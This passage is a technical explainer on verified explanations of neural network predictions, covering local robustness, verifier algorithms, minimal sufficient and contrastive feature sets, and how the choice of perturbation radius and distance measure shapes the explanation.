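# Verified explanations of single predictions and what they show about a model's overall robustness

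## Robustness, verifiers and the origin of verified explanations

A verified explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is a set of input features together with a proof that, as long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the other features alters the prediction. Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the explanation consists of the applicant's income and existing debt. The proof guarantees that the model also rejects every other application with the same income and debt, as long as the other entries stay within limits that somebody has to set beforehand. Researchers developed such explanations mainly for safety-critical uses, where an explanation that merely looks plausible can do harm.

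Each proof concerns one prediction. Whether a collection of such proofs supports any claim about the model as a whole depends largely on the definitions used.

### Robustness around one input

A classifier assigns an input, which is a list of numbers called features, to one of a fixed set of classes. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel in a greyscale image or a column in a table of loan applications. A neural network classifier computes one output score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

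Small changes to an input, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can flip the prediction. Defining "small" requires a distance between the original input x and a changed input x′. The l0 distance counts how many features differ, the l1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the l∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the size of the largest single change. If the features (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) become (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the l0 distance is 2, the l1 distance is 0.3 and the l∞ distance is 0.2. Much of the verification literature uses l∞. A small l∞ distance allows every pixel of an image to get a little lighter or darker at once, but no pixel to change by a lot.

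The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs that a claim covers, for example all inputs within l∞ distance ε of x. The number ε (epsilon) is the radius of the region. An adversarial example is an input inside the region that gets a different prediction from x. If the region contains none, the classifier is locally robust at x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

The formula compares the model's predictions with each other, not with the correct label, so a classifier can be locally robust around an input it misclassifies.

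A claim of local robustness also applies to only one input and one radius. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined one network, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. They found adversarial examples around the first input at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that there are none at 0.025. Around the fifth, they proved local robustness out to 0.1. A result at one input therefore does not carry over to another, and global robustness, a condition on all inputs at once, needs its own definition and proof.

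### How a verifier reaches a proof

Testing cannot establish local robustness, because the region around an input contains far more inputs than anyone could try. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a property for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates the property.

Each neuron in a layer of a neural network forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Most work on verification uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but the kink in ReLU at zero makes verification difficult.

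A typical verifier starts by using the range of each feature within the region to compute a range for every neuron in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the output scores. It then computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score minus the highest rival score. If that bound is above zero, every input in the region gets the same prediction, and the proof is finished. The true values always lie inside the computed ranges, but these ranges can be much too wide, and the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

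A toy network with one input shows the problem. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5.

The output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 is always 0.5, but a verifier that uses plain intervals can't prove that it is positive. Each ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and interval subtraction treats the two terms as unrelated. The verifier therefore bounds y between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it can't rule out negative values.

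To fix this, the verifier splits the region at x = 0, where the ReLU bends. When x is negative, both terms are 0, so y = 0.5. When x is zero or positive, both terms equal x, and the verifier must track them as linear terms to find that y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. If it tracked only their ranges, it would subtract one range of 0 to 1 from another and get the same loose answer as before. The two cases cover the whole region, so y = 0.5 everywhere.

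Tracking linear terms without splitting is not quite enough to prove that y is positive either. Between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on the ReLU are 0 and x from below and (x + 1)/2 from above. These bounds guarantee only that y is at least |x|/2, which is 0 at x = 0.

Full-scale verifiers do the same thing many times. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the standard loop, called branch and bound. The verifier searches for an adversarial example and computes bounds. If neither step settles the problem, it picks one ReLU and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where that ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not. It repeats this on every open subproblem until all are settled or time runs out.

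With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases, but in practice a verifier often has to check far fewer. Katz and colleagues tested a verifier on networks of 300 ReLUs. It used a method for solving linear constraints and split on a ReLU only as a last resort. After it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds had often fixed the cases of all the rest. Proof time still rises steeply with the size of the region. At the fifth aircraft input, the proof took 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and about four hours for radius 0.1.

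A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounding on its own is sound but incomplete, as the toy network showed when interval bounding could not prove a true property. For ReLU networks, splitting can make the method complete, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on that piece and standard methods can check it exactly.

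The algorithm behind a "verified" result may be sound and complete on paper, but its implementation may not be. In practice users impose time limits, so the verifiers that De Palma and colleagues consider can return three answers: robust, adversarial example found, or inconclusive. Rounding errors can also undermine soundness. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound, then implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed. They regularly checked the accumulated error, but acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

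Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can avoid the exponential worst case. Nobody knows an algorithm that quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them. *Reluplex* proves NP-completeness by translating logical formulas into networks. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. A network built from enough of these pieces can encode a hard logic puzzle, so a program that quickly found property-violating inputs would also quickly solve the puzzle.

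*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. The search for a violating input is NP-complete, while proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) explains. A particular network may still be easy to verify, but no verifier is guaranteed to be fast on all networks unless P = NP, which would be very surprising.

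### From importance scores to proofs

The best-known explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, don't use a verifier. LIME perturbs the input many times, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as importance scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, averaging how far the model's expected output shifts when a feature becomes fixed, over all combinations of other fixed features. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) points out that neither method examines how the model works inside. Because LIME's sample is finite, it can miss a nearby input that changes the prediction. The shifts that SHAP averages can cancel out. For a three-feature model in the same survey, fixing the first feature moves the expected output from 13/16 to 1/2, yet that feature's SHAP score is exactly 0 because shifts in other combinations go the opposite way.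 Such scores may still be useful as summaries, but no score, high or low, proves that holding a feature fixed preserves the prediction.

Explanations that carry a proof appeared in 2018, in two lines of work. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts with classifiers that compute the probability of a class and answer "yes" when it passes a threshold. With yes/no features, such a classifier is a function from lists of yes/no values to a yes/no answer. It can therefore be rewritten as a decision diagram, a branching chart of feature tests that ends in "yes" or "no", which a program can use to answer questions about all possible inputs exactly. The paper's "prime-implicant explanation" is a set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to the decision and contains no superfluous ones.

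The running example is a university admissions classifier whose four features are work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. The classifier admits a student with all four, and this prediction has three explanations, each a set of features that suffices for admission: work experience and grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and grades. One prediction can therefore have several correct explanations of different lengths, and a person who sees only one cannot tell that the others exist.

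Shih and colleagues also explained a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican congressman they found 30 explanations, the shortest of which contain nine votes. With those nine fixed, the classifier predicts "Republican" for all 128 combinations of the other seven. The drawback of the method is that building the diagram is NP-hard, and in the worst case the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features.

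In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) wrote a neural network as a set of constraints instead of using the diagram. They then repeatedly used a solver to check whether any input agrees with the original on the features kept so far but gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that there is none, the kept features are enough to guarantee the prediction. They called the results abductive explanations, after abduction, which in logic means reasoning from an observation back to what would account for it. Marques-Silva now treats the abductive and prime-implicant views as equivalent.

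The networks were tiny, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons, on datasets of 9 to 32 features. The better of the two kinds of solver usually took less than a second per explanation. The average explanation retained between 28.5% and 86.7% of the features, depending on the dataset. For networks that distinguished images of two handwritten digits, an explanation took about 53 seconds on average and retained roughly 64% of the 784 pixels.

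Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four small neural networks on the congressional votes and explained their predictions for the same Republican. They got explanations of three to five votes instead of nine, and suggested that neural networks might generalize better than Bayesian ones. The evidence for this is weak, because each network is a different function from the Bayesian classifier, and a short explanation shows only that the network's answer for this congressman depends on few votes. That could mean that the network generalizes well or that it relies too heavily on those few votes.

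In both 2018 papers, the features outside the explanation may take any value. This is natural for yes/no votes. For images, it means that the prediction must hold for every pattern of noise in the free pixels, including patterns no camera would produce, which is probably part of why the digit explanations were so large. Later work confined the free features to a perturbation region, so that each may move by at most ε from its original value. De Palma and colleagues call the result a robust explanation. The restriction weakens the claim, which now covers only nearby inputs, but it turns every question about an explanation into a local robustness query with some features frozen, which existing verifiers can answer directly.

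VeriX, a tool from a Stanford group that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, takes this approach. In *VeriX* (Wu, 2024), one of the tool's developers shows an explanation for a handwritten "2" that includes background pixels as well as the stroke. Some of the dark pixels to the left and in the middle have to stay dark, or the classifier could label the image a "0" or a "3".

Wu contrasts VeriX with Anchors, a sampling-based method that selects segments of an image as the explanation and has no formal guarantee. On a "keep right" traffic sign, replacing the background around the segments Anchors selected made the classifier answer "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The Anchors explanation failed, but replacing the background is a far bigger change than the small perturbations VeriX covers, so the example is little evidence of whether a VeriX explanation would have held under the same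 change.

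## What the proof says about one prediction

To check an explanation, a verifier proves a single formula. Let x be the original input, R the perturbation region around it, and S a set of features. S is sufficient for the prediction at x if

for every x′ in R with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, class(x′) = class(x).

The features in S stay at their original values. All the others may change in any combination that keeps x′ inside R.

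Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, because fixing one more feature only removes inputs that the formula has to cover. In the extreme case, the set of all features is sufficient for every prediction of every model, since the only input left to check is x itself. "All 784 pixels" is therefore a provable explanation for any digit image, but it is useless because it leaves no pixels out.

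A sufficient set is minimal if it can't lose any feature:

S is sufficient, and for every i in S, the set S without i is not sufficient.

Testing the features one at a time is enough. If a much smaller part of S were sufficient, adding features back to it would produce a sufficient set that lacks just one feature of S, and the test would find that set.

A sufficient set S is smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features, so |S| ≤ |T| for every sufficient set T. In the university admissions example, all three explanations are minimal, but only "work experience and grades" is smallest, because the other two contain three features each. Most tools look for a minimal set because finding a smallest one is computationally hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the yes/no version of this problem is complete for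 the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is even harder than NP.

Papers use different names for the same sets. Marques-Silva calls any sufficient set a "weak abductive explanation" and drops the "weak" when the set is minimal. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call the minimal kind a "sufficient reason". Wu calls the output of VeriX an "optimal robust explanation" and defines "optimal" to mean minimal, not necessarily smallest.

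### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a classifier with three features, each of which can be any real number:

class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃; otherwise class 0.

The input is (1, 1, 1), which gets class 1 because 4 is at least 2. The perturbation region contains every input within l1 distance 1 of it, so the absolute changes to the three features can total at most 1.

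Suppose x₁ stays at 1. The condition 0 < x₁ < 2 then holds, and the other condition fails only if x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4. That sum starts at 2 and can rise by at most 1, so it never exceeds 3. The prediction therefore cannot change, so {x₁} is sufficient.

The class can change if x₁ varies while x₂ and x₃ stay at 1. Huang and Marques-Silva give the inputs (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1), which both get class 0. A smaller decrease to x₁ = 0.4 also gives class 0, because 4x₁ is then 1.6 and the condition 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃ requires at least 2. Fixing x₂ and x₃ doesn't guarantee the prediction, so no set that lacks x₁ is sufficient. The sufficient sets are the four that contain x₁, and {x₁} is the only minimal one.

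The opposite question is which features can alter the prediction when everything else stays put. A set of features C is contrastive if

there is an x′ in R with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and class(x′) ≠ class(x).

The input (0.4, 1, 1) shows that {x₁} is contrastive. The set {x₂, x₃} is not, because the prediction is safe while x₁ stays at 1. Every contrastive set must therefore contain x₁, so {x₁} is again the only minimal one. The same set is both sufficient and contrastive here because of the particular example and the radius. With no limit on the changes, changing x₂ or x₃ alone could break the second condition, and only all three features together would be sufficient.

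### Contrastive sets and adversarial examples

For any adversarial example in the region, the list of features it changes, without their values, is by definition a contrastive set. Conversely, every contrastive set has at least one adversarial example that changes only features in the set. For instance, the input (0.6, 1.3, 1.3) lies at distance 1 from the original and gets class 0, because 2.4 is less than 2.6. It changes all three features, so {x₁, x₂, x₃} is contrastive too, though not minimal.

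A contrastive set identifies features that can change the prediction and guarantees an adversarial example somewhere within the full radius, but it doesn't show how little those features would have to change. Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger claim, which Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) repeat in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. They say that if the features changed by an input in the region form a contrastive set, then some adversarial example lies no farther from the original than that input. Their own classifier is a counterexample to the claim as stated. The input (0.9, 1, 1) changes only x₁, and {x₁} is contrastive, but there is no adversarial example within distance 0.1 of (1, 1, 1).

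### Why the two kinds of set always overlap

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Suppose a sufficient set S and a contrastive set C had no feature in common. Some adversarial example changes only features in C, so it leaves every feature in S at its original value. But S is sufficient, so the model must give that example the original prediction, which contradicts its being adversarial.

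Conversely, any set H that shares a feature with every contrastive set is sufficient. If it weren't, some adversarial example would leave every feature in H unchanged. The features it changes would then form a contrastive set that shares no feature with H.

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. Huang and Marques-Silva prove this duality for explanations with a distance limit and trace the idea to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosis.

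The admissions classifier makes a better illustration than the three-feature one, because it has several explanations to work with. The minimal sufficient sets for the student with all four features were:

- work experience and grades
- work experience, first-time status and the exam
- first-time status, the exam and grades

No single feature appears in all three explanations, so no single change can turn this admission into a rejection. Of the six possible pairs of features, five include at least one feature from every explanation. The exception is first-time status and the exam, since neither appears in the explanation "work experience and grades". The classifier would therefore reject the student if both features in any of the five pairs changed, but it would still admit a student who lacked only first-time status and a passed exam. This follows from the list of explanations, without another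 query to the classifier.

The same reasoning can help check whether an explanation is as short as possible. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive sets is a smallest explanation. Even an incomplete list of contrastive sets gives a lower bound on the size of any explanation. For example, if two of the sets share no features, every explanation needs at least two features.

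Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. By duality, the relevant features are also exactly those that occur in some minimal contrastive set. A necessary feature belongs to every sufficient set, so it forms a contrastive set by itself, and changing it alone can flip the prediction. Changing a feature that is relevant but not necessary can flip the prediction only if other features change too.

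### The empty explanation

If S is the empty set, no feature has to keep its value, so the formula for sufficiency becomes the definition of local robustness. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when the classifier is locally robust at x. Izza and Marques-Silva note that the empty set is then the only minimal sufficient set and that there are no contrastive sets. Wu treats this case as having no meaningful explanation and suggests a larger ε.

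A minimal explanation that contains even one feature proves that an adversarial example exists somewhere in the region. If the classifier were locally robust at x, every feature could be removed from the explanation. It is therefore a mistake to present a non-empty minimal explanation as a sign that the model is robust around this input, since it shows the opposite. For each feature in the explanation, VeriX also outputs an input on which the prediction changes.

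The argument holds only for minimal explanations, and not every verified explanation is minimal. When a verifier runs out of time on a feature, the program can keep that feature in the explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva show that the result is still sufficient, but it may contain features that could have been removed. Such an explanation can therefore be non-empty even if the model is perfectly robust locally. Readers can ask for the adversarial example itself, which would prove that the model is not locally robust.

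A verified explanation proves local robustness only for inputs where the listed features keep their values. This condition can be very restrictive. In the three-feature example, the perturbation region is a solid octahedron around (1, 1, 1). Holding x₁ at 1 leaves a square through its middle, and the proof covers all of that square but nothing outside it, such as an input with x₁ = 0.99.

For this classifier, the strict condition is narrower than it needs to be. A little algebra shows that every input in the region gets class 1 as long as x₁ is at least 2/3 and less than 2. Marques-Silva's survey describes "inflated explanations", which can express a guarantee like this because they give each listed feature a range or set of allowed values instead of a single one. The difference hardly matters for yes/no votes, but it matters a lot for an applicant's income, since few other applicants will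 earn exactly the same amount.

The proof assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay fixed. Whether this is realistic depends on what changes the image. Noise in a camera sensor affects every pixel, so the proof covers almost none of the noisy versions of the image, even if the noise is well within ε.

### What the proof leaves open

Like local robustness, sufficiency does not depend on the correct label, so VeriX produces an explanation whether or not the prediction is accurate, as Wu remarks. If a classifier approves every loan, the minimal explanation for every prediction is the empty set, even when the borrower will default.

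The explanation may also be one of several, as it was for the admitted student. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a classifier with two features between 0 and 1, and specify its output at four points. The rule "class 1 if x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, otherwise class 0" fits all four. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and each feature can move by at most 0.5. If x₁ stays at 1, the sum can't drop below 1.5, so {x₁} is sufficient. By symmetry, {x₂} is sufficient too. The empty set is not, because both features can drop to 0.5, which makes the sum exactly 1 and changes the output to class 0. This prediction therefore has two minimal explanations with no feature in common.

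Which explanation a user sees can depend on the arbitrary order in which the program tries the features. A program that tries to free x₂ first will succeed, then have to keep x₁ and report {x₁}, while one that starts with x₁ will report {x₂}. Both explanations are correct, so a feature's absence from one of them proves little about whether the model uses it.

Suppose the program reports {x₁}. The omitted feature x₂ still affects the output score. If the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, it starts at 1, and changing x₂ alone can lower it to 0.5 without changing the class. This matters if somebody uses the score as well as the class, such as a bank that approves loans by class but sets the interest rate by score. Wu calls the features outside an explanation "irrelevant", which is accurate only for the predicted class, and only while the listed features stay fixed. By Marques-Silva's definition, x₂ is relevant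 because it makes up the other explanation.

The bank could remedy this by proving a different property. Wu's definition includes a number δ that bounds how far the output may move. It is meant for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, and Wu sets it to 0 for classifiers so that the class must stay the same. The bank could treat its score as a regression output and ask for a set of features that keeps the score within δ of its original value. Such a set may have to be larger, since it must rule out every change in the score greater than δ, not only those that cross the decision threshold.

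Changing a listed feature alone may not flip the prediction, either. With x₂ at 1, lowering x₁ to 0.5 leaves the sum at 1.5 and the class unchanged, even though x₁ is the entire explanation. Minimality guarantees only that the prediction can change if x₁ is free along with the omitted features. The inputs that VeriX returns for each listed feature may therefore differ from the original in the omitted features as well. If an explanation of a rejected loan lists "income", that doesn't show that a higher income, with everything else the same, would get the loan approved. Changing income alone can flip the prediction only if income is a necessary feature, one that occurs in every minimal explanation, and even then the change might have to be a decrease.

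### How people read such a set

All these limits can be seen in the definitions, but the person who receives an explanation usually sees only a list of features. Nobody seems to have published a user study of verified explanations, so the evidence on how people would read them comes from related kinds of explanation.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant study of how people misread explanations, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 crowd workers in the UK explanations of models that predict disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be completely faithful, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misunderstanding. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

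One explanation plotted how the prediction depends on two of the seven measurements while the other five stay constant. An accompanying statement claimed that these two were the most influential. The plot doesn't establish this, though it is easy to see why someone would think so. Across all four kinds of explanation, participants found it harder to recognize what an explanation left out than to understand what it showed. The kinds they understood best also misled them most, and participants who read too much into an explanation tended to be overconfident about it.

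None of the four kinds was a sufficient set, so applying the result here takes some guesswork, though the guess seems fairly safe. A short list of features labeled "explanation" encourages readers to think these features are the most important, but the usual importance scores don't measure sufficiency. In Marques-Silva's three-feature model, the feature with a SHAP score of exactly 0 is sufficient by itself, because the output cannot change once that feature is fixed.

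Anchors explanations are closer in form to verified explanations, since they also list features that are supposed to be nearly enough to determine the prediction. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants predicted a detector's output before and after seeing explanations. Anchors brought no statistically significant improvement, and participants rated it the least useful of three methods. They rated LIME the most useful, although their predictions became 13% worse after they saw its explanations. This suggests that people's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it helped them.

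Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts, using loan decisions and five explanation tools, including Anchors. Participants trusted a biased model less the better they understood it, mainly because they noticed the bias. This is mildly encouraging for explanations in general. But the comprehension test included a question about which feature had the most predictive power for a decision. A sufficient set doesn't contain that information, so a reader who understood it perfectly should decline to answer that question. The study therefore can't show whether people interpret a sufficient set correctly. Such evidence is scarce for other methods too. Kaufman and colleagues cite a survey that found only 22% of explainability tools come with a user study of comprehension.

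With images, the features may also mean nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), neural networks classified small photographs very accurately from 5% of the pixels, with the rest masked. People who saw the same pixels classified 19.2% of the images correctly, compared with roughly 94% when they saw the full images. These pixel sets preserved the prediction under one kind of masking, but nobody had verified them over a perturbation region. A proof would have made the claim about the network more reliable, but it wouldn't have made the pixels easier to interpret.

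Better presentation may help somewhat. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which grouping details together improved people's understanding, while removing details reduced their mental effort. Both benefits would be useful for long verified explanations, which Marques-Silva concedes can be much larger than a person can take in. Grouping is harmless as long as the group contains only features from the explanation. For example, a program can display neighbouring pixels as one patch, or income and debt as "finances". But if the set of features is minimal, the proof needs every one of them, so a display that drops one to save the reader effort shows a set that is no longer sufficient.

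## Choosing which changes to the input count

For the same model and prediction, the correct explanation can be empty, contain one feature, or list every feature, depending on which input changes the proof has to cover. Somebody has to choose those changes, and a verifier can't check whether the choice was sensible.

### How the explanation changes with the radius

The three-feature classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva shows how much depends on the radius alone. It gives class 1 to inputs with 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is again (1, 1, 1). If x₁ falls by a while x₂ and x₃ rise by b and c, the second condition becomes 4(1 − a) ≥ 2 + b + c. The class therefore changes once

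4a + b + c > 2.

The condition 0 < x₁ < 2 doesn't affect the breakpoints, because x₁ must change by at least 1 to violate it, while a decrease of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to change the class.

Under the l1 distance, a + b + c can be at most ε. An adversary who may change x₁ should put the whole change there, because x₁ counts four times as much as each of the others. The class changes when 4ε > 2, so the explanation is empty up to and including radius 0.5. Above 0.5, changing x₁ alone can flip the class, so every sufficient set must contain x₁. With x₁ fixed, b + c must exceed 2 to flip the class, so {x₁} is sufficient up to radius 2. Above 2, raising x₂ alone or x₃ alone can also flip the class, so only all three features together are sufficient.

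The l∞ distance gives a different picture, because a, b and c can now all reach ε at once. With x₂ fixed and the other two free, for example, the left-hand side reaches 4ε + ε = 5ε, which exceeds 2 when ε is above 0.4. The same sum for every other set of free features gives this table:

| l∞ radius | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x₁}; {x₂}; {x₃} |
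| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x₁}; {x₂, x₃} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {x₁} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {x₁, x₂}; {x₁, x₃} |
| above 2 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |

At radius 1.5, {x₁} is a correct explanation under l1 but incorrect under l∞, so a radius means little unless the distance measure is stated with it.

A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at any smaller radius, because the proof already covers every input in the smaller region. But a proof at radius 0.05 gives no guarantee at 0.06. The size of the smallest explanation therefore never falls as the radius grows, since any set that is sufficient at the larger radius would also be sufficient at the smaller one.

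A feature that appears in a minimal explanation at a small radius need not appear in one at a larger radius. For example, a program may report {x₂} at l∞ radius 0.4 but has to report {x₁} at 0.6. The reported explanation can also shrink as the radius grows, from {x₂, x₃} at 0.5 to {x₁} at 0.6.

Huang and Marques-Silva remark that the number of minimal explanations never falls as the radius grows. The table contradicts this, and so does their two-feature classifier, where {x₁} and {x₂} are both minimal explanations for the input (1, 1) at l∞ radius 0.5.

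At radius 1, lowering either feature alone to 0 changes the class, so both features must stay fixed, and {x₁, x₂} is the only minimal explanation. The number of minimal explanations has fallen from two to one. The collection of contrastive sets does grow with the radius, as Huang and Marques-Silva correctly prove, because any adversarial example in the smaller region is also in the larger one.

### One handwritten zero at several radii

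Wu and the other VeriX developers tested the effect of the radius ε using an image of a handwritten "0". They lowered ε from 100% of the brightness range to 10% and then to 5%, and coloured each pixel by the radius at which it dropped out of the explanation. Some pixels could take any brightness without affecting the prediction, and more became free at each smaller radius. At 5%, the pixels that still had to stay fixed roughly traced the shape of the zero. At 1%, every pixel was free, so the explanation was empty.

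This is only one image, but it shows that the choice of ε partly determines which pixels are identified as "the pixels the model relies on". The colour map is more informative than an explanation at one radius, but readers may mistake each colour for the amount that pixel can change regardless of how the others change. The proof at 100% lets only the first group of pixels vary, while the proof at 5% lets a larger group vary, each by at most 5%. Neither covers an image in which the first group changes completely while the rest of the larger group changes by 5%.

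Separate runs at different radii may not produce nested explanations, as the switch from {x₂} to {x₁} in the table shows. A program can force the explanations to nest by starting at the largest radius and keeping every freed pixel free at each smaller radius. Monotonicity guarantees that the explanations remain valid.

For its main comparisons, VeriX set ε to 5% for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, that is about 13 levels for the digits and little more than one for the signs. Both sets of explanations are proven, but the proofs for the signs cover only very slight changes. VeriX acknowledges that choosing ε is not trivial and leaves the choice to the user. This is reasonable for a general tool, but a user who has already seen the colour map can pick whichever ε gives the most appealing picture.

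### Unbounded changes and distance limits

Letting the free features take any value seems to avoid the problem, since there is no radius to choose. It also gives the strongest guarantee. It is often the right choice for yes/no features, or for a short form with a few options per question.

Even so, "any value" depends on the values each feature can take. In the three-feature classifier, every real number is allowed, and the unbounded explanation contains all three features. If each feature could only lie between 0 and 2, x₂ + x₃ could never exceed 4, and {x₁} would be sufficient with no distance limit. So whoever enters the feature ranges into the verifier is also choosing a region, perhaps without noticing.

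With many continuous features, unbounded explanations tend to become useless. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) explained neural networks that classify texts as positive or negative. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation at a radius of only 0.1 was the entire review. Allowing larger changes can't make the smallest explanation smaller, so it remains the entire review at every larger radius and for unbounded changes.

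The common distance limits suit different kinds of change. An l∞ limit fits a slight error in every measurement, while an l0 limit fits data-entry errors of any size in a few fields. An l1 limit caps the total change, so a large error in one feature leaves less room for errors in the rest.

The lp norms all treat a unit of one feature like a unit of another. If a loan application lists income in dollars and the number of dependants, an l∞ radius of 2 lets income change by only two dollars but lets the number of dependants fall from three to one. Rescaling the features helps only if the new scale reflects how much each one varies. Giving each feature its own limits, such as 5% for income and no change for dependants, is usually clearer. A verifier that starts from a range for each feature can handle these limits without modification.

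When features can only take values at fixed steps, a radius smaller than the step allows no change to the input, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the step was 0.61, so they used a radius of 0.62. At a radius of 0.5, every prediction would have counted as robust and every minimal explanation would have been empty, because the region would have contained only the original image.

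A region can also be too large for its purpose. At a radius of 100%, the free pixels of a digit can form part of a different digit. If the changed image really is an "8", the model should change its answer, and a proof that it doesn't would show that the model is wrong. The explanation would still count as sufficient, because the definition of sufficiency doesn't depend on the correct label.

### Nearby words

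Networks that process language first turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. In La Malfa and colleagues' experiments, each embedding had five numbers. An l-p ball around a word's embedding is easy to define but hard to interpret, because most points in it correspond to no word. Whether it contains another word depends on how close together the embeddings are in that part of the space.

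La Malfa and colleagues therefore preferred a region built from actual words. For each word in the text, they find the k words with the nearest embeddings, then draw the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains them all. Each free word may move anywhere in its own box. The proof then covers every combination of replacements of the free words by their k neighbours. They found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and verification was faster.

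The box still contains many points that are not words, including some outside the tightest convex shape around the k neighbours. Using that shape instead would exclude those outside points but be slower to verify. A successful proof still holds because the box includes all the real replacements. But the explanation may include a word only because some meaningless point in its box changes the prediction. A set that is minimal for the box may therefore not be minimal for real replacements, and the adversarial example that the verifier returns may not correspond to actual words.

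The neighbours also come from the embedding, which in these experiments was trained on the sentiment task itself and so places words with similar sentiment close together. This is a sensible measure of similarity for the task, but the replacements for a positive word will tend to be other positive words, so the guarantee may be weaker than "any similar word" suggests. Two models with different embeddings will also have different regions at the same k, so it would be unfair to compare the lengths of their explanations as if only the models differed.

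La Malfa and colleagues' comparison with Anchors shows how much the verdict on an explanation depends on which changes are considered. Anchors rates an explanation by its precision, the share of sampled changes that leave the prediction intact. For fully connected networks on short movie reviews, its explanations had an average precision of 0.996 under replacements proposed by a language model, but only 12.5% were sufficient over boxes with k = 15. For convolutional networks, precision averaged 0.995, and none were sufficient with k = 25. Some of this gap exists because a verifier finds rare failures that sampling misses, and some may come from points in the boxes that are not words, but the published figures don't separate the two.

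The choice of k can also determine whether a model looks biased. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, within the region can alter the decision. One of their examples uses k = 27 and another uses k = 375. A box around 375 neighbours may cover a large part of the vocabulary, so calling a decision biased is a much weaker claim at k = 375 than at k = 27.

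Computing time can also tempt people under a deadline to choose whatever radius the verifier can handle. As the ball radius increased from 0.01 to 0.1, the explanations grew from 5 ± 5 words to 7.5 ± 2.5, a modest increase given the spread. The running time of the faster of two algorithms rose from about 8 seconds to about 42 minutes, and at some radii the search for an explanation timed out.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

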